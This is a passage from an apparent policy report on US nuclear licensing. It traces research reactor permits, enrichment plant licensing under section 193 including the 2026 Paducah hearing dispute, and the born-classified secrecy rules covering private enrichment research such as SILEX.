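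Trade unions challenged the permit for the fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie in court, arguing that a regulator would find it hard to refuse a licence to a finished reactor after the owner had spent heavily on it. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1961, holding that the AEC could leave its final decision on safety until the operating licence and that the owner was building at its own risk.

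As construction nears its end, the owner submits a final safety analysis report that describes the reactor as built, gives the results of the promised research and fills in the details left out of the first report. The NRC then has to find that the owner has built what the permit described and is competent to run it, and that there is reasonable assurance that the reactor will operate safely. NRC staff normally make this decision, with a hearing if someone who could be affected asks for one and raises a valid issue. Each person who will work the controls also needs a licence.

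The operating licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the reactor runs. After receiving the licence, the owner can load the fuel and bring the reactor to criticality, subject to any licence conditions.

### Hermes and Abilene since their permits

The NRC issued the Hermes permit about 26 months after the application. Kairos broke ground in July 2024 and began safety-related construction in May 2025, according to Kairos Power's *U.S. Department of Energy to Provide HALEU for Hermes Demonstration Reactor* (2026). The Energy Department agreed to supply Hermes with high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. It is also investing up to $303 million in the project.

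Workers were still building the foundations in April 2026. The permit had required Kairos to finish by 31 December 2026, but the NRC moved the deadline to 30 April 2029, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Test Reactor Gains Extension Without Environmental Snags*.

Abilene Christian got its construction permit on 16 September 2024, 25 months after applying and two weeks ahead of the NRC's published target. It was the first research reactor permit in decades, according to Patel's *ACU Secures NRC Permit to Build Research Molten Salt Nuclear Reactor*. The university expected to apply for its operating licence in the first half of 2025.

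Instead, the project left the NRC's process. In December 2025 Natura Resources, which is developing the reactor with the university, signed an agreement to have the Energy Department authorise it. Rusty Towell, who runs the university's reactor laboratory, told Nuclear Newswire (*Natura executes an OTA with the DOE*, 2025) that the project had "efficiently navigated" NRC licensing and that the change would not delay it. He also thanked the department for helping the project obtain fuel and salt.

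The Department of Energy approved a safety design agreement for the reactor in July 2026. World Nuclear News' *Molten salt reactor gets US safety design approval* (2026) describes this as the first step of the new process. So almost two years after getting its NRC permit, the project was back near the start of a safety review. By September the department had delivered more than 4,700 pounds of the special salt the reactor needs, according to DOE's *Department of Energy Provides Rare Salt Material to Natura Resources* (2026).

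### Licences without an expiry date

Until recently, the owner of a research reactor also had to renew its operating licence with the NRC. The first licence lasted up to 40 years and a renewal usually lasted 20. Renewal was a formality until the mid-1970s, when the NRC decided that extending a licence was like issuing a new one and began requiring a complete technical review.

The NRC struggled to keep up with these reviews. It suspended them for several years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, and after the September 2001 attacks it put many aside to work on security. The reactors kept running in the meantime, because an owner who applied to renew a licence at least 30 days before it expired could continue under it until the NRC decided. Some did so for many years.

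In 2009 the NRC began to match the depth of each renewal review to the reactor's power. For reactors below 2 megawatts, the staff concentrated on design and operation, accident analysis and technical specifications, and relied on earlier reviews where they could. Reactors of 2 megawatts or more still had a full review. Of the 31 reactors then operating, 26 were below 2 megawatts, according to the NRC's *Non-Power Reactor (NPR) License Renewal Rulemaking* (2012).

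In December 2024, the NRC published a rule that ended licence expiry dates for research reactors under section 104c, except testing facilities. Instead of renewing their licences, the owners must send the NRC an updated safety report at least every five years. Commercial reactors and testing facilities still need renewals, and their owners must now apply two years before the licence expires to keep running during the review.

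The NRC planned to remove the expiry date by order for any existing reactor it had already reviewed under its 1996 guidance. The remaining owners have to go through one last renewal first.

The NRC argued that these reactors hold little radioactive material, age slowly and rarely change. Of the 30 facilities it considered eligible, 26 keep their cores under water in a pool or tank, and all of those except the ones at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Davis, can do without an emergency cooling system. The main parts that could become unsafe with age are the metal casing around the fuel and the control instruments. Owners already inspect the fuel, and a failed instrument shuts the reactor down. Together, the owners request only about five licence amendments a year.

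The change weakens the NRC's position in one way, because the owner no longer has to renew the licence by showing that the reactor is still safe enough to run. The licence continues unless the NRC finds a reason to change, suspend or revoke it. The public also loses a regular chance to challenge the reactor, although anyone can still petition the NRC to act.

In return, the NRC gets better information. Under the old system it might wait 20 years or more for a new safety report, and some of the reports it received did not describe the reactors accurately. The trade seems sensible for a small reactor that hardly changes.

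### How heavy is the burden?

By 2012, NRC commissioners were among those complaining that license renewal was burdensome. A small university reactor may have one part-time employee, and the larger research reactors have only four or five full-time staff, who have to answer the NRC's questions on top of their normal work.

The savings are modest, however. The NRC estimated that the 2024 rule would save licensees $5.5 million over 20 years, after subtracting the cost of the new reports. That comes to about $166,000 for the average facility, or $8,300 a year, and less once future savings are discounted. The NRC expected to save $12 million itself, more than two-thirds of the total.

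The new test for research licences saves even less, about $44,000 in total by the NRC's estimate. Roughly half of that goes to the NRC and the rest to 32 licensees, at under $700 each. The NRC did not expect the change to attract any new applicants.

These estimates cover only the savings from two rules. They leave out the other costs of holding a licence, such as inspections and security, and the experiments staff could have done instead of paperwork. But the renewal backlog did not stop research, because in every case the old licence stayed in force while the NRC reviewed the renewal application.

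A first licence is a greater burden, since the owner can't build the reactor while waiting for it. Hermes and the Abilene reactor each spent more than two years in review for the construction permit alone. Even so, construction is likely to take Kairos longer than the permit did, and Abilene Christian's project held a permit for 15 months before it changed its plans. Reviews can also get faster once the staff know a design. They finished the safety review of Hermes 2 nearly four months early and used about 60 per cent fewer resources, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

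None of this evidence covers people who considered building a research reactor but never applied. The long gap before the Abilene permit could mean that few people wanted a new research reactor, or that the prospect of licensing deterred those who did. We can't tell which from the NRC's figures, because they cover only licence holders.

### Changes under the 2025 order

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to overhaul its rules. The order called for a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor. Hermes and Abilene, which applied before the order, had each taken more than 18 months to complete the first of the two steps.

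The NRC had begun work on the April 2026 rule on research and commercial licences before the order, and it treated the rule separately from this overhaul.

The order also called for a faster route for designs that the Energy Department or the military had already tested. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors use analyses and test data from those demonstrations (Patel 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The rule doesn't change the steps for licensing a research reactor, but the broader revision of reactor licensing that the NRC has proposed under the order could.

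Natura is well placed to use the October rule because it plans to run the Abilene reactor under the Energy Department's authority while it seeks NRC licences for separate commercial plants. Test results from Abilene could support those applications even though the NRC will not have licensed that reactor to operate.

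## Licensing an enrichment plant before construction

Until 1990 the law treated an enrichment plant like a reactor, so a private owner would have needed a construction permit first and an operating licence later. No private company had yet built one, but a consortium called Louisiana Energy Services (LES), whose partners included Urenco, was planning a centrifuge plant near Homer, Louisiana. On 15 November 1990 President Bush signed an amendment that replaced the two steps with a single licence to build and operate. The provision is now section 193 of the Atomic Energy Act.

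The NRC put the change into its rules in 1992, moving enrichment plants from Part 50, which covers reactors, to Parts 40 and 70, which cover source material and special nuclear material. According to *Final Rule Entitled "Uranium Enrichment Regulations"* (Beckjord, 1992), the agency received one comment letter on its proposal, from lawyers for LES. The agency estimated that the paperwork would take an average of 60,000 hours per response, about a year's work for 30 people.

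### What section 193 requires

Because a single licence covers construction and operation, the NRC has to decide about operation before construction starts. It can't leave difficult questions until the plant is built, as it can with a reactor. Section 193, printed in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires no further licensing action before the plant starts operating. The owner is less likely to end up with a finished plant it isn't allowed to use, and opponents get one hearing instead of two opportunities for one.

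Congress attached several conditions to this simpler procedure. It declared that every enrichment plant licence is a major federal action significantly affecting the environment, so the NRC has to write a full environmental impact statement. Even for a small plant, the NRC can't use the shorter assessment that sufficed for the Abilene reactor. It must finish the statement before the hearing ends.

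The NRC must hold the hearing even if nobody objects. The hearing must be "on the record", meaning the decision must rest on evidence formally entered in the case. The NRC can't issue the licence until the hearing is over and it has published a decision.

The owner also needs liability insurance. Reactor owners come under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal scheme that pools their insurance and caps what they can owe after an accident. Congress excluded new enrichment plants from that scheme and told the NRC to set the amount of insurance. The insurance must cover the toxic and explosive properties of uranium compounds as well as their radioactivity, because the main danger at these plants is chemical. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to produce hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive poison. In January 1986 an overfilled cylinder of it burst at a uranium plant in Gore, Oklahoma,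 and the fumes killed a worker.

Congress also required proof that money will be available to clean up the site, for instance through a trust fund or a bond. Before operations start, NRC inspectors must check that the owner has built the plant as the licence describes.

The move to the rules on materials also suited LES because the Act's restrictions on foreign ownership of reactors don't apply to enrichment licences under section 193, except for USEC and its successors. For everyone else, the NRC has to find only that the licence would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". Foreign companies own the Eunice plant and two of the three newest projects.

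### How the staff judge safety

An applicant for an enrichment plant licence does an integrated safety analysis. The applicant goes through the plant process by process, lists what could go wrong, and rates each accident by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. For a research reactor, the applicant analyses one worst-case accident instead.

Under NRC rules (10 CFR 70.61), any credible accident that could give a worker a dose of 100 rem, or someone outside the site 25 rem, must be "highly unlikely". The same applies to accidents that could cause a comparably dangerous chemical exposure. Less serious accidents must be "unlikely". The applicant must also show that no process could accidentally reach criticality, for example because too much enriched uranium collected in one vessel.

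The analysis fills so many documents that the applicant keeps much of it, and NRC staff visit to review a sample. According to the NRC's *Understanding the Licensing Process*, they briefly review many processes to see whether the applicant has missed anything, then examine a few possible accidents in detail to see whether it has applied its own method correctly. They can approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

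### The Claiborne failure

LES applied for a license for the Louisiana plant, the Claiborne Enrichment Center, in January 1991. The application was the first test of the new procedure and went badly.

The site lay between two small, almost entirely black communities, Forest Grove and Center Springs. Residents formed a group, Citizens Against Nuclear Trash, and contested the licence before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the NRC's panel of administrative judges. They argued that LES couldn't pay for the plant, that nobody needed it, and that race had influenced the choice of site. As LES narrowed its list from 78 candidate sites to one, the average black share of the population within a mile of the sites rose from about 28 per cent to 97 per cent.

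In May 1997 the board refused the licence because the NRC staff had not properly investigated whether the choice was discriminatory. The commissioners overruled the board on that point in April 1998, holding that environmental law did not require an inquiry into the company's motives. But they agreed that the staff had to reassess some of the harm to residents, including the effect of moving the road that joined the two communities. LES withdrew its application that month, more than seven years after filing it.

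One rule from the case made later applications easier. The board had found that LES was not financially qualified, and the commissioners reversed that too. They decided that an applicant can get a licence before it has raised the money, as long as the licence forbids it to start construction until it has. The NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026) describes the condition they accepted for LES. The owners had to put up at least 30 per cent of the project's cost, with firm commitments for the rest and long-term sales contracts that covered the plant's costs and a return on the investment.

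### Test plants

Two of the companies that sought commercial licences after Claiborne also built test facilities, and both did so without going through section 193.

USEC, the company formed when the government privatised its enrichment business, applied in February 2003 to run a "Lead Cascade" of up to 240 full-size centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio. The plant recombined its enriched and depleted streams and withdrew only samples, so it had no product to sell. The NRC wrote a short environmental assessment and issued the licence in February 2004.

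The NRC evidently did not regard the Lead Cascade as an enrichment facility in the legal sense, because Section 193 would then have required a full environmental statement. The NRC also left the Lead Cascade out of its 2026 count of the enrichment plants whose licensing it had handled. Many people would consider 240 machines more than laboratory scale, so the machines' purpose seems to have mattered more than their number.

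GE-Hitachi, a venture of General Electric and the Japanese company Hitachi, needed even less to test SILEX, an Australian laser process that is secret under American law although private companies developed it. According to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*, the company built its "Test Loop" inside an existing nuclear fuel factory at Wilmington, North Carolina, and ran it under the factory's licence.

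Both companies applied for a commercial licence before they had the results of these tests, and the NRC granted both licences before the testing was finished. USEC applied in August 2004, six months after getting the Lead Cascade licence, and received the commercial licence in April 2007. The linked centrifuges first ran together later that year. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), the subsidiary that GE-Hitachi set up for the laser process, applied in June 2009. According to GLE's *History*, the company commissioned the Test Loop in 2010 and finished the first phase of testing in 2013, a year after the NRC licensed the full-scale plant.

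The order makes sense because the NRC has to find that a plant would be safe and secure, and a plant can be both even if it enriches uranium less efficiently than its owner hoped. The tests mainly helped the companies decide whether to spend money on the plants.

### Four commercial licences, one full-scale plant

LES applied again in December 2003, for a plant at Eunice, New Mexico, where local politicians wanted it. Two campaign groups, the Nuclear Information and Resource Service and Public Citizen, contested the licence, mainly over the large amounts of depleted uranium, or tails, that the plant would produce. The commissioners ruled in 2005 that the tails counted as low-level radioactive waste and that handing them to the Energy Department was a plausible way to dispose of them. The NRC issued the licence in June 2006. Later applicants have relied on both 2005 rulings.

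The French company Areva got a licence in 2011 for Eagle Rock, a centrifuge plant near Idaho Falls. GLE got one on 25 September 2012 for its laser plant at Wilmington.

The table counts the months from the main application to the licence. For the last two plants it uses the NRC's target date.

| Plant | Applied | Licensed | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiborne, Louisiana (LES) | January 1991 | Never | 87, until withdrawal | LES withdrew in April 1998 |
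| Lead Cascade, Ohio (USEC) | February 2003 | February 2004 | 12 | Ran as a test facility |
| Eunice, New Mexico (LES) | December 2003 | June 2006 | 30 | Operating since 2010 |
| Piketon, Ohio (USEC) | August 2004 | April 2007 | 32 | Small demonstration line since 2023 |
| Eagle Rock, Idaho (Areva) | December 2008 | October 2011 | 33 | Not built; licence ended in 2018 |
| Wilmington, North Carolina (GLE) | June 2009 | September 2012 | 39 | Not built; licence ended in 2021 |
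| Paducah, Kentucky (GLE) | June 2025 | November 2026 | 17 | Not yet built |
| Project IKE, Tennessee (Orano) | March 2026 | Target April 2027 | 13 | Under review |
| Paducah, Kentucky (General Matter) | September 2026 | Target April 2028 | 19 | Under review |

Of the four commercial plants the NRC licensed between 2006 and 2012, only Eunice became a full-scale plant. The other three had their licences, so licensing didn't stop them. USEC couldn't finance its plant and went bankrupt in 2014, re-emerging as Centrus. Global Laser Enrichment says it shelved Wilmington because of a worldwide surplus of enrichment capacity. Areva asked the NRC to terminate the Eagle Rock licence, and the NRC also terminated the Wilmington licence in January 2021.

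### The physicists' petition

The Wilmington application also raised a question that the NRC's review wasn't designed to address. In the SILEX process, an infrared laser excites the uranium hexafluoride molecules that contain uranium-235 as they pass in a cold jet of gas. The excited molecules stay apart while the rest clump together, so the two can be separated. GLE says this process enriches uranium more at each stage and needs a smaller plant and less electricity.

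Those advantages worried some physicists. Intelligence agencies look for secret enrichment plants partly by their size and power supply, so a laser plant might be easier to hide. In November 2010 Francis Slakey petitioned the NRC on behalf of the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists. He asked the NRC to require anyone applying to build an enrichment or spent-fuel reprocessing plant to include an assessment of the proliferation risk, meaning the risk that the project would help nuclear weapons spread.

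The NRC refused in June 2013, nearly nine months after it licensed the Wilmington plant. It said a separate assessment was unnecessary because its existing rules on secrecy, physical security and accounting for material, together with its work with other agencies, already dealt with the danger.

The two sides were largely talking about different risks. Existing rules are meant to keep the plant's own uranium and secrets from the wrong people. This is a serious task, because Wilmington would have had a capacity of 6 million SWU a year. At 193 SWU per kilogram, that is enough separative work for about 31 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, although *Laser enrichment update* (2012) reported that the licence limited enrichment to 8 per cent. Slakey's petition also raised a risk that would remain even if nothing leaked. If the plant succeeded commercially, every other government would see that laser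 enrichment worked, and some might put more money and people into developing their own version.

The NRC had a reasonable practical objection to making applicants assess this risk. A company can't see the intelligence on foreign weapons programmes, and it has an obvious interest in finding the risk low. But these are reasons for the government to do the assessment. The Act already requires the NRC to find that a licence would not harm the common defence and security, and Congress didn't limit that finding to theft and leaks. After the refusal, an applicant still did not have to address whether its plant would encourage others to copy it.

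### The Paducah application

GLE's second attempt at a commercial plant started with waste from the government's gaseous diffusion plant near Paducah, Kentucky. That plant closed in 2013 and left huge stocks of depleted uranium hexafluoride, some of which the Energy Department agreed in 2016 to sell to GLE. This material, known as tails, is what remained after the old plant had removed part of the uranium-235. Some local reports mistakenly call it spent nuclear fuel, which comes out of a reactor.

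GLE plans to enrich the tails to the natural level of 0.7 per cent uranium-235. If the tails contained 0.35 per cent and the new plant left 0.15 per cent in its waste, producing each kilogram of natural-grade uranium would require about 2.8 kilograms of tails and 0.8 SWU. Other plants could then enrich the product into reactor fuel. GLE also asked for permission to enrich natural uranium up to 8 per cent.

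By this time Silex Systems, the Australian company that invented the process, owned 51 per cent of GLE and Cameco of Canada owned the rest. The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC; (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026) shows that the NRC let GLE submit its application in parts, with the environmental report in December 2024 and the safety analysis on 27 June 2025. The NRC accepted the application for review on 4 August 2025 and gave GLE until March 2026 to describe how it would protect classified equipment and documents.

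Two petitioners asked for a hearing in May 2026. The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental law group, argued that the Energy Department might lack legal authority to sell the tails, a doubt that the Government Accountability Office had also raised, according to WKMS's *Kentucky environmental group petitions for federal hearing on GLE's nuclear license request* (2026). The council also objected that the environmental review relied on generic data instead of a study of the site. *Update on Paducah Enrichment*, published by TMIA, a group critical of nuclear power, adds that some of those generic findings came from a study of reactors. The other petitioner, Michael McVicker of Paducah, cited the risk of earthquakes and the combined effects of GLE's plant and a second enrichment plant planned next door.

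GLE and the NRC staff opposed the petitions, and the licensing board rejected them on 9 July. To get a hearing, a petitioner must establish standing, by showing that the project could harm them personally, and raise at least one issue that the NRC accepts as relevant and properly supported. To show standing, the council relied on a member who lived 17 miles from the site. The board noted that this was more than three times the greatest distance at which the NRC had presumed standing in an enrichment case, and that he had not explained how contamination might reach him. It rejected McVicker's petition partly because he had left out his address. The board also found every issue inadmissible, according to WKMS's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026).

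The board followed precedent on standing, and 17 miles is a long way from a plant whose worst accidents are chemical leaks. The question about the tails is harder to dismiss, because if the Energy Department lacked the power to sell them, GLE would have a licensed plant without the material it was designed to process. But the board only had to decide whether the question belonged in the licensing case, so the NRC never ruled on whether the sale was legal.

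The council appealed on 3 August. In late October the NRC published its final environmental statement, in which its staff recommended the licence, and at about the same time it dismissed the appeal. According to WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site*, the staff expected small to moderate effects on surface water, wildlife, traffic and the local economy. The plant would disturb a little less than half an acre of wetland.

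The NRC issued the licence on 30 November 2026, about 16 months after accepting the application and two months ahead of schedule. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* refers to a dismissed lawsuit by the council and local residents. This appears to mean their petitions for a hearing within the NRC, which were not a court case.

The NRC called the review "twice as fast as historical reviews of commercial enrichment facilities", according to Freedom Bunker's *NRC Clears GLE’s Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early* (2026). The dates in the table support this. The four earlier commercial licences took an average of 33 or 34 months from the main application, and the Paducah licence took 17. Even counted from the environmental report, Paducah took 23 months, less than any of the four. The staff had already reviewed the same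 company's laser process at Wilmington, which must have helped.

GLE hopes to start production by 2030 but had not yet made a final decision to invest when it got the licence, according to Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant*.

### A hearing without evidence

The NRC also saved time at Paducah by changing the hearing while the review was under way. In March 2026 the commissioners had planned two separate proceedings. Opponents could request a contested hearing on their own objections, and the licensing board would then hold the hearing that section 193 requires, whatever happened to those requests. The board would question the staff and GLE, mostly in writing, and decide whether the staff's review was good enough to support a licence, without repeating the staff's work. It would have had up to three months for this after receiving the staff's testimony.

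The commissioners changed their approach on 7 August, in an order on another plant, Orano's Project IKE. They did not intend to hold an uncontested hearing on that application if there was a contested one. They also substituted a simpler procedure for the formal, trial-like one that NRC rules prescribe for enrichment plants, citing a 2004 appeals court decision that the simpler procedure can satisfy a requirement for a hearing on the record.

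The commissioners told the board to keep the record open and refer its ruling to them even if it had rejected every objection before hearing any evidence. Matthew Marzano, one of the five commissioners, thought this prepared the way for treating any such record as the contested hearing that Congress required. He wrote that it "hollows out the statute's requirement".

Marzano objected that Congress had not passed a law abolishing mandatory hearings for enrichment plants. He wrote that he did not oppose abolishing them through legislation, and he had supported recent changes to the mandatory hearing process for other licences. He quoted a congressman who told the House in 1990 that the compromise bill provided for "a mandatory full adjudicatory public hearing" before the NRC issued a combined licence. He also warned that improvised changes would make the process less certain for applicants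 and could lose more time than they saved.

His warning came true within three weeks. In the NRC's *Order* (2026) of 26 August, the commissioners cancelled the mandatory hearing for Paducah, reopened the contested case that the board had closed in July, and declared it the required hearing. All five answered "Aye" at the public meeting, according to the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2026), but they were confirming votes they had already cast, so the answers don't show whether Marzano had changed his mind.

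The hearing process for the Paducah licence therefore consisted of two petitions, the replies to them and a ruling that denied the petitioners a hearing, so no witness gave evidence about the plant. Section 193 requires the NRC to prepare its environmental statement before the hearing is completed. The board closed the case in July, but the final statement did not appear until October, which is probably why the commissioners had to reopen the case.

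Marzano had the better reading of the law. Congress ordered the NRC to conduct a hearing on the licensing of the plant, and a decision that two people may not take part in a hearing is hard to describe as a hearing itself. The commissioners' approach does have some merit. When nobody has a valid objection, a mandatory hearing mostly checks work that the staff have already checked, and the agency can point to its long reviews as evidence of care. A court might have to settle the legal question if someone with standing challenges an enrichment licence. In October the Kentucky Resources Council had not decided whether to pursue its case further.

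### Orano and General Matter

Orano, which is mostly owned by the French state, applied on 27 March 2026 to build a centrifuge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The NRC accepted the application on 21 May and aims to finish its review by 30 April 2027. The schedule is short partly because Areva, Orano's predecessor, had already taken the Eagle Rock design through licensing, but the staff will still do a complete review. According to World Nuclear News' *US enrichment plant begins accelerated review*, Orano promised a detailed comparison of the two plants, and the NRC said the schedule would hold only if the similarities proved useful.

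Opponents of Orano's plant had 60 days from the published notice to ask for a hearing. The commissioners told the licensing board to decide within 140 days which objections it would accept and to rule on them within 315 days. They also wanted the board to start hearing evidence promptly instead of waiting for the staff's safety and environmental reports. This could save months, but opponents would have to challenge an unfinished staff review.

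General Matter, a Californian start-up, plans a $1.5 billion plant on Energy Department land at Paducah, next to GLE's site. It applied in September 2026, and the NRC accepted the application in October. The company wants to make ordinary reactor fuel first. It plans to ask in 2027 for an amendment allowing it to make HALEU, the more highly enriched fuel that Kairos needs for Hermes.

General Matter's chief executive, Scott Nolan, called 2027 "the year of construction" in WKMS's *Federal agency accepts license application for General Matter's uranium enrichment operation* (2026), but Freedom Bunker reports that the NRC's review schedule runs to April 2028. The company can clear and prepare the land in the meantime, but it can't begin building the enrichment plant until it has the licence, so Nolan is counting on the NRC to finish early again.

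## Secrecy rules on private enrichment research

A company that designs a centrifuge on a computer needs no NRC licence, but its results may already be secret by law. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or moved to another category. Enrichment produces special nuclear material, so the definition covers a new way of enriching uranium, no matter who invents it.

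### Secret from the start

Information usually becomes a government secret when an official judges that its release would harm national security and classifies it. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done for it, or be under its control. Restricted Data needs neither this decision nor a link to the government. Officials call it "born classified" because it is secret from the moment somebody creates it, as Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*.

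A private inventor can therefore create an official secret with their own money. The Act doesn't forbid this, but it bars the inventor from passing the data to anyone who lacks authorisation. An inventor without a security clearance could also lose the right to keep the data.

The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Congress considered in 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. One witness told the Senate committee that the two ran together "in indescribable confusion". Congress instead restricted nearly everything and let the AEC release whatever proved harmless. The 1954 Act made releases easier by requiring the AEC to find only that publication posed no "undue risk", rather than that it would not adversely affect the common defence and security.

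### Access permits

Industry could not develop commercial reactors without seeing some of the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets. From 1951 the AEC let selected companies join study groups, and by December 1954 there were eighteen of them. The 1954 Act did not expressly provide for showing Restricted Data to businesses, so the AEC used its administrative powers to create the access permit on 20 April 1955. A permit holder could see Restricted Data that concerned civil uses of atomic energy and was relevant to its business. By July 1956 the AEC was reporting a growing number of requests from industry for classified information.

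In return, a company accepted government control over who could work on its project. Employees needed a "Q" clearance to see the most sensitive data, or an "L" clearance, which was easier to get, to see only material marked Confidential. The company couldn't publish its results or show them to an investor who had no clearance.

Permits for enrichment work also came to include commercial terms. The holder had to let the government use its technical and economic data for enrichment at a reasonable royalty, and offer the same terms to other parties, American or foreign, if the AEC asked.

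### Small plants that would be hard to find

The AEC had a particular reason to worry about centrifuges because scientists captured by the Soviet Union had solved many of the problems that led the Manhattan Project to give up on them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, had found that centrifuges kept breaking down. One of the captured scientists, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, described the Soviet work to American officials in 1957 and reproduced it at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960 with AEC support.

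In February 1960 Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, reported that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant that could supply a few bombs. It estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden could produce bomb-grade uranium in about five years, Israel or Brazil in about six and a half, and Cuba or Egypt in about eight with outside help. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) summarises the report.

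Such a plant would fit in a modest building and use far less electricity than gaseous diffusion, the method the United States relied on, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers. A chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded in 1961 that there was very little chance of finding a centrifuge plant if its owner tried to hide it. Since the government could not count on finding the plants, it tried to restrict the knowledge needed to build them.

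### The talks of 1960

American secrecy would achieve little by itself, because West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges openly for commercial use. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three small machines from a German firm. The United States and its allies, who still had occupation powers in West Germany, blocked the sale, but Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, according to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015).

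In June 1960, AEC chairman John McCone told Secretary of State Christian Herter that General Electric and Dow Chemical hoped to develop centrifuges without classification. McCone expected secrecy and export controls to work only "for a while". Herter thought the technology too dangerous to leave uncontrolled.

In July American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London. The Germans were more willing to classify new work than the Americans had expected, but West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and secret nuclear research would look like a breach of that promise. German law also prevented the government from classifying information that the British or Dutch left unclassified, so each country's decision depended on the others.

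Much of the science was already in print. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch programme, pointed out that the Germans had published widely on how gas flows in a centrifuge and how to link machines together, but he thought the unpublished know-how might still be worth protecting. British experts, who had already classified their own work, warned that someone using only published information might be able to build a plant that was uneconomic but could still make bomb material.

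The negotiations soon leaked. A trade newsletter reported them in the summer, and in October the *New York Times* put the story on its front page as a threat to arms control. The negotiations were meant to keep centrifuges secret, but newspaper readers around the world now learned that centrifuges might be a cheap route to a bomb. West Germany classified its new work anyway, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. The four governments never put the arrangement in a treaty, and it became known as the "gentlemen's agreement".

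### How private centrifuge work ended

The AEC at first let American companies do their own centrifuge research under access permits. In the mid-to-late 1960s it asked four permit holders to stop, and all four did. Quist doesn't name the companies or give an exact date. General Electric and Dow had been interested in 1960, but it isn't clear whether either was among the four.

Two documents make 1967 a likely date. Around January of that year, an AEC task force reported that centrifuges, especially with the agency's latest improvements, could help more countries get nuclear weapons, and get them sooner. The task force supported the existing secrecy. By Burr's account, no more than 600 people had ever held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and about half a million for nuclear weapons. Each company that entered the field would have added to the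 600. In December, the AEC published a notice about private isotope separation research that distinguished centrifuges and gaseous diffusion from all other methods.

Under that notice and another in August 1972, a company could research any other method without classification until the work showed a "reasonable potential" for producing practical quantities of special nuclear material. In 1972 the AEC also told anyone working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, according to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists.

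The four companies depended on the AEC for data and clearances, and they could not openly sell or publish what they had learned. The AEC could therefore end their work without relying on a facility licence, and apparently without a formal order. A company with its own data and no permit would have had less reason to comply.

The AEC's policy changed again within a few years, as foreign competition grew. Physics Today (1973) reported that government and industry agreed they needed to move quickly to meet the foreign challenge in enrichment, and discussed how private companies might enter the business. According to an Atomic Energy Commission record (1974), an official described the financial terms to the commissioners in August 1974. A private company that used the AEC's technology to sell enrichment would pay the agency 3 per cent of the revenue. If the company chose not to enter the business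 and the government used the company's patents and data to expand government capacity, the government would pay the company a royalty.

### SILEX and KMS

Silex Systems began developing the SILEX laser process in 1992, and USEC bought rights to it in 1996. Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* reports that when USEC abandoned another laser method, AVLIS, SILEX became the only laser process the company was still considering.

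On 26 June 2001 the Department of Energy published its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*. The notice is only a few sentences long and does not identify which parts of the process are classified. It was the first published under a 1998 regulation that limits how the government classifies private information. The Secretary of Energy or the deputy must make the decision personally and in writing, and the department must announce it to the public.

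The government has reportedly classified privately generated information in cases other than SILEX. Secrecy News later described SILEX as the only such case, but then published a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who ran the Energy Department's classification office, remembered at least one other case, involving a technology similar to AVLIS. Bryan Siebert, a former head of the office, recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also treated as classified some laser fusion technology belonging to KMS Fusion, a private company. Laser fusion uses lasers to squeeze a small pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse, and some of the physics is also relevant to hydrogen bombs.

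Both men were speaking from memory, but Quist gives some support to the second account. He writes that questions arose in the late 1960s and early 1970s over Restricted Data from a private company, which he doesn't name, working on controlled fusion. SILEX is better described as the first case under the 1998 regulation than as the only case.

### The free-speech objection

On the day of the SILEX notice, Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called the decision "a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech". Its example was a citizen who thinks of a nuclear weapon design and sketches it on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim. The objection is stronger here than for ordinary secrets, because the citizen has taken no government job, signed no secrecy agreement and seen no government document.

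The government answers that a method for enriching reactor fuel may also work for bombs, and that nobody can take a design back once it is public, so punishing the inventor afterwards would not help. This is a good reason to keep details secret when they would save a weapons programme significant time, but a much weaker reason for a law that covers all enrichment data, including data that would not help such a programme.

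No court has made a final ruling on whether the government can impose this kind of secrecy on private information. A court came closest in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on the hydrogen bomb. A federal district judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Quist knows of no other case in which the government has sued a private party for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret.

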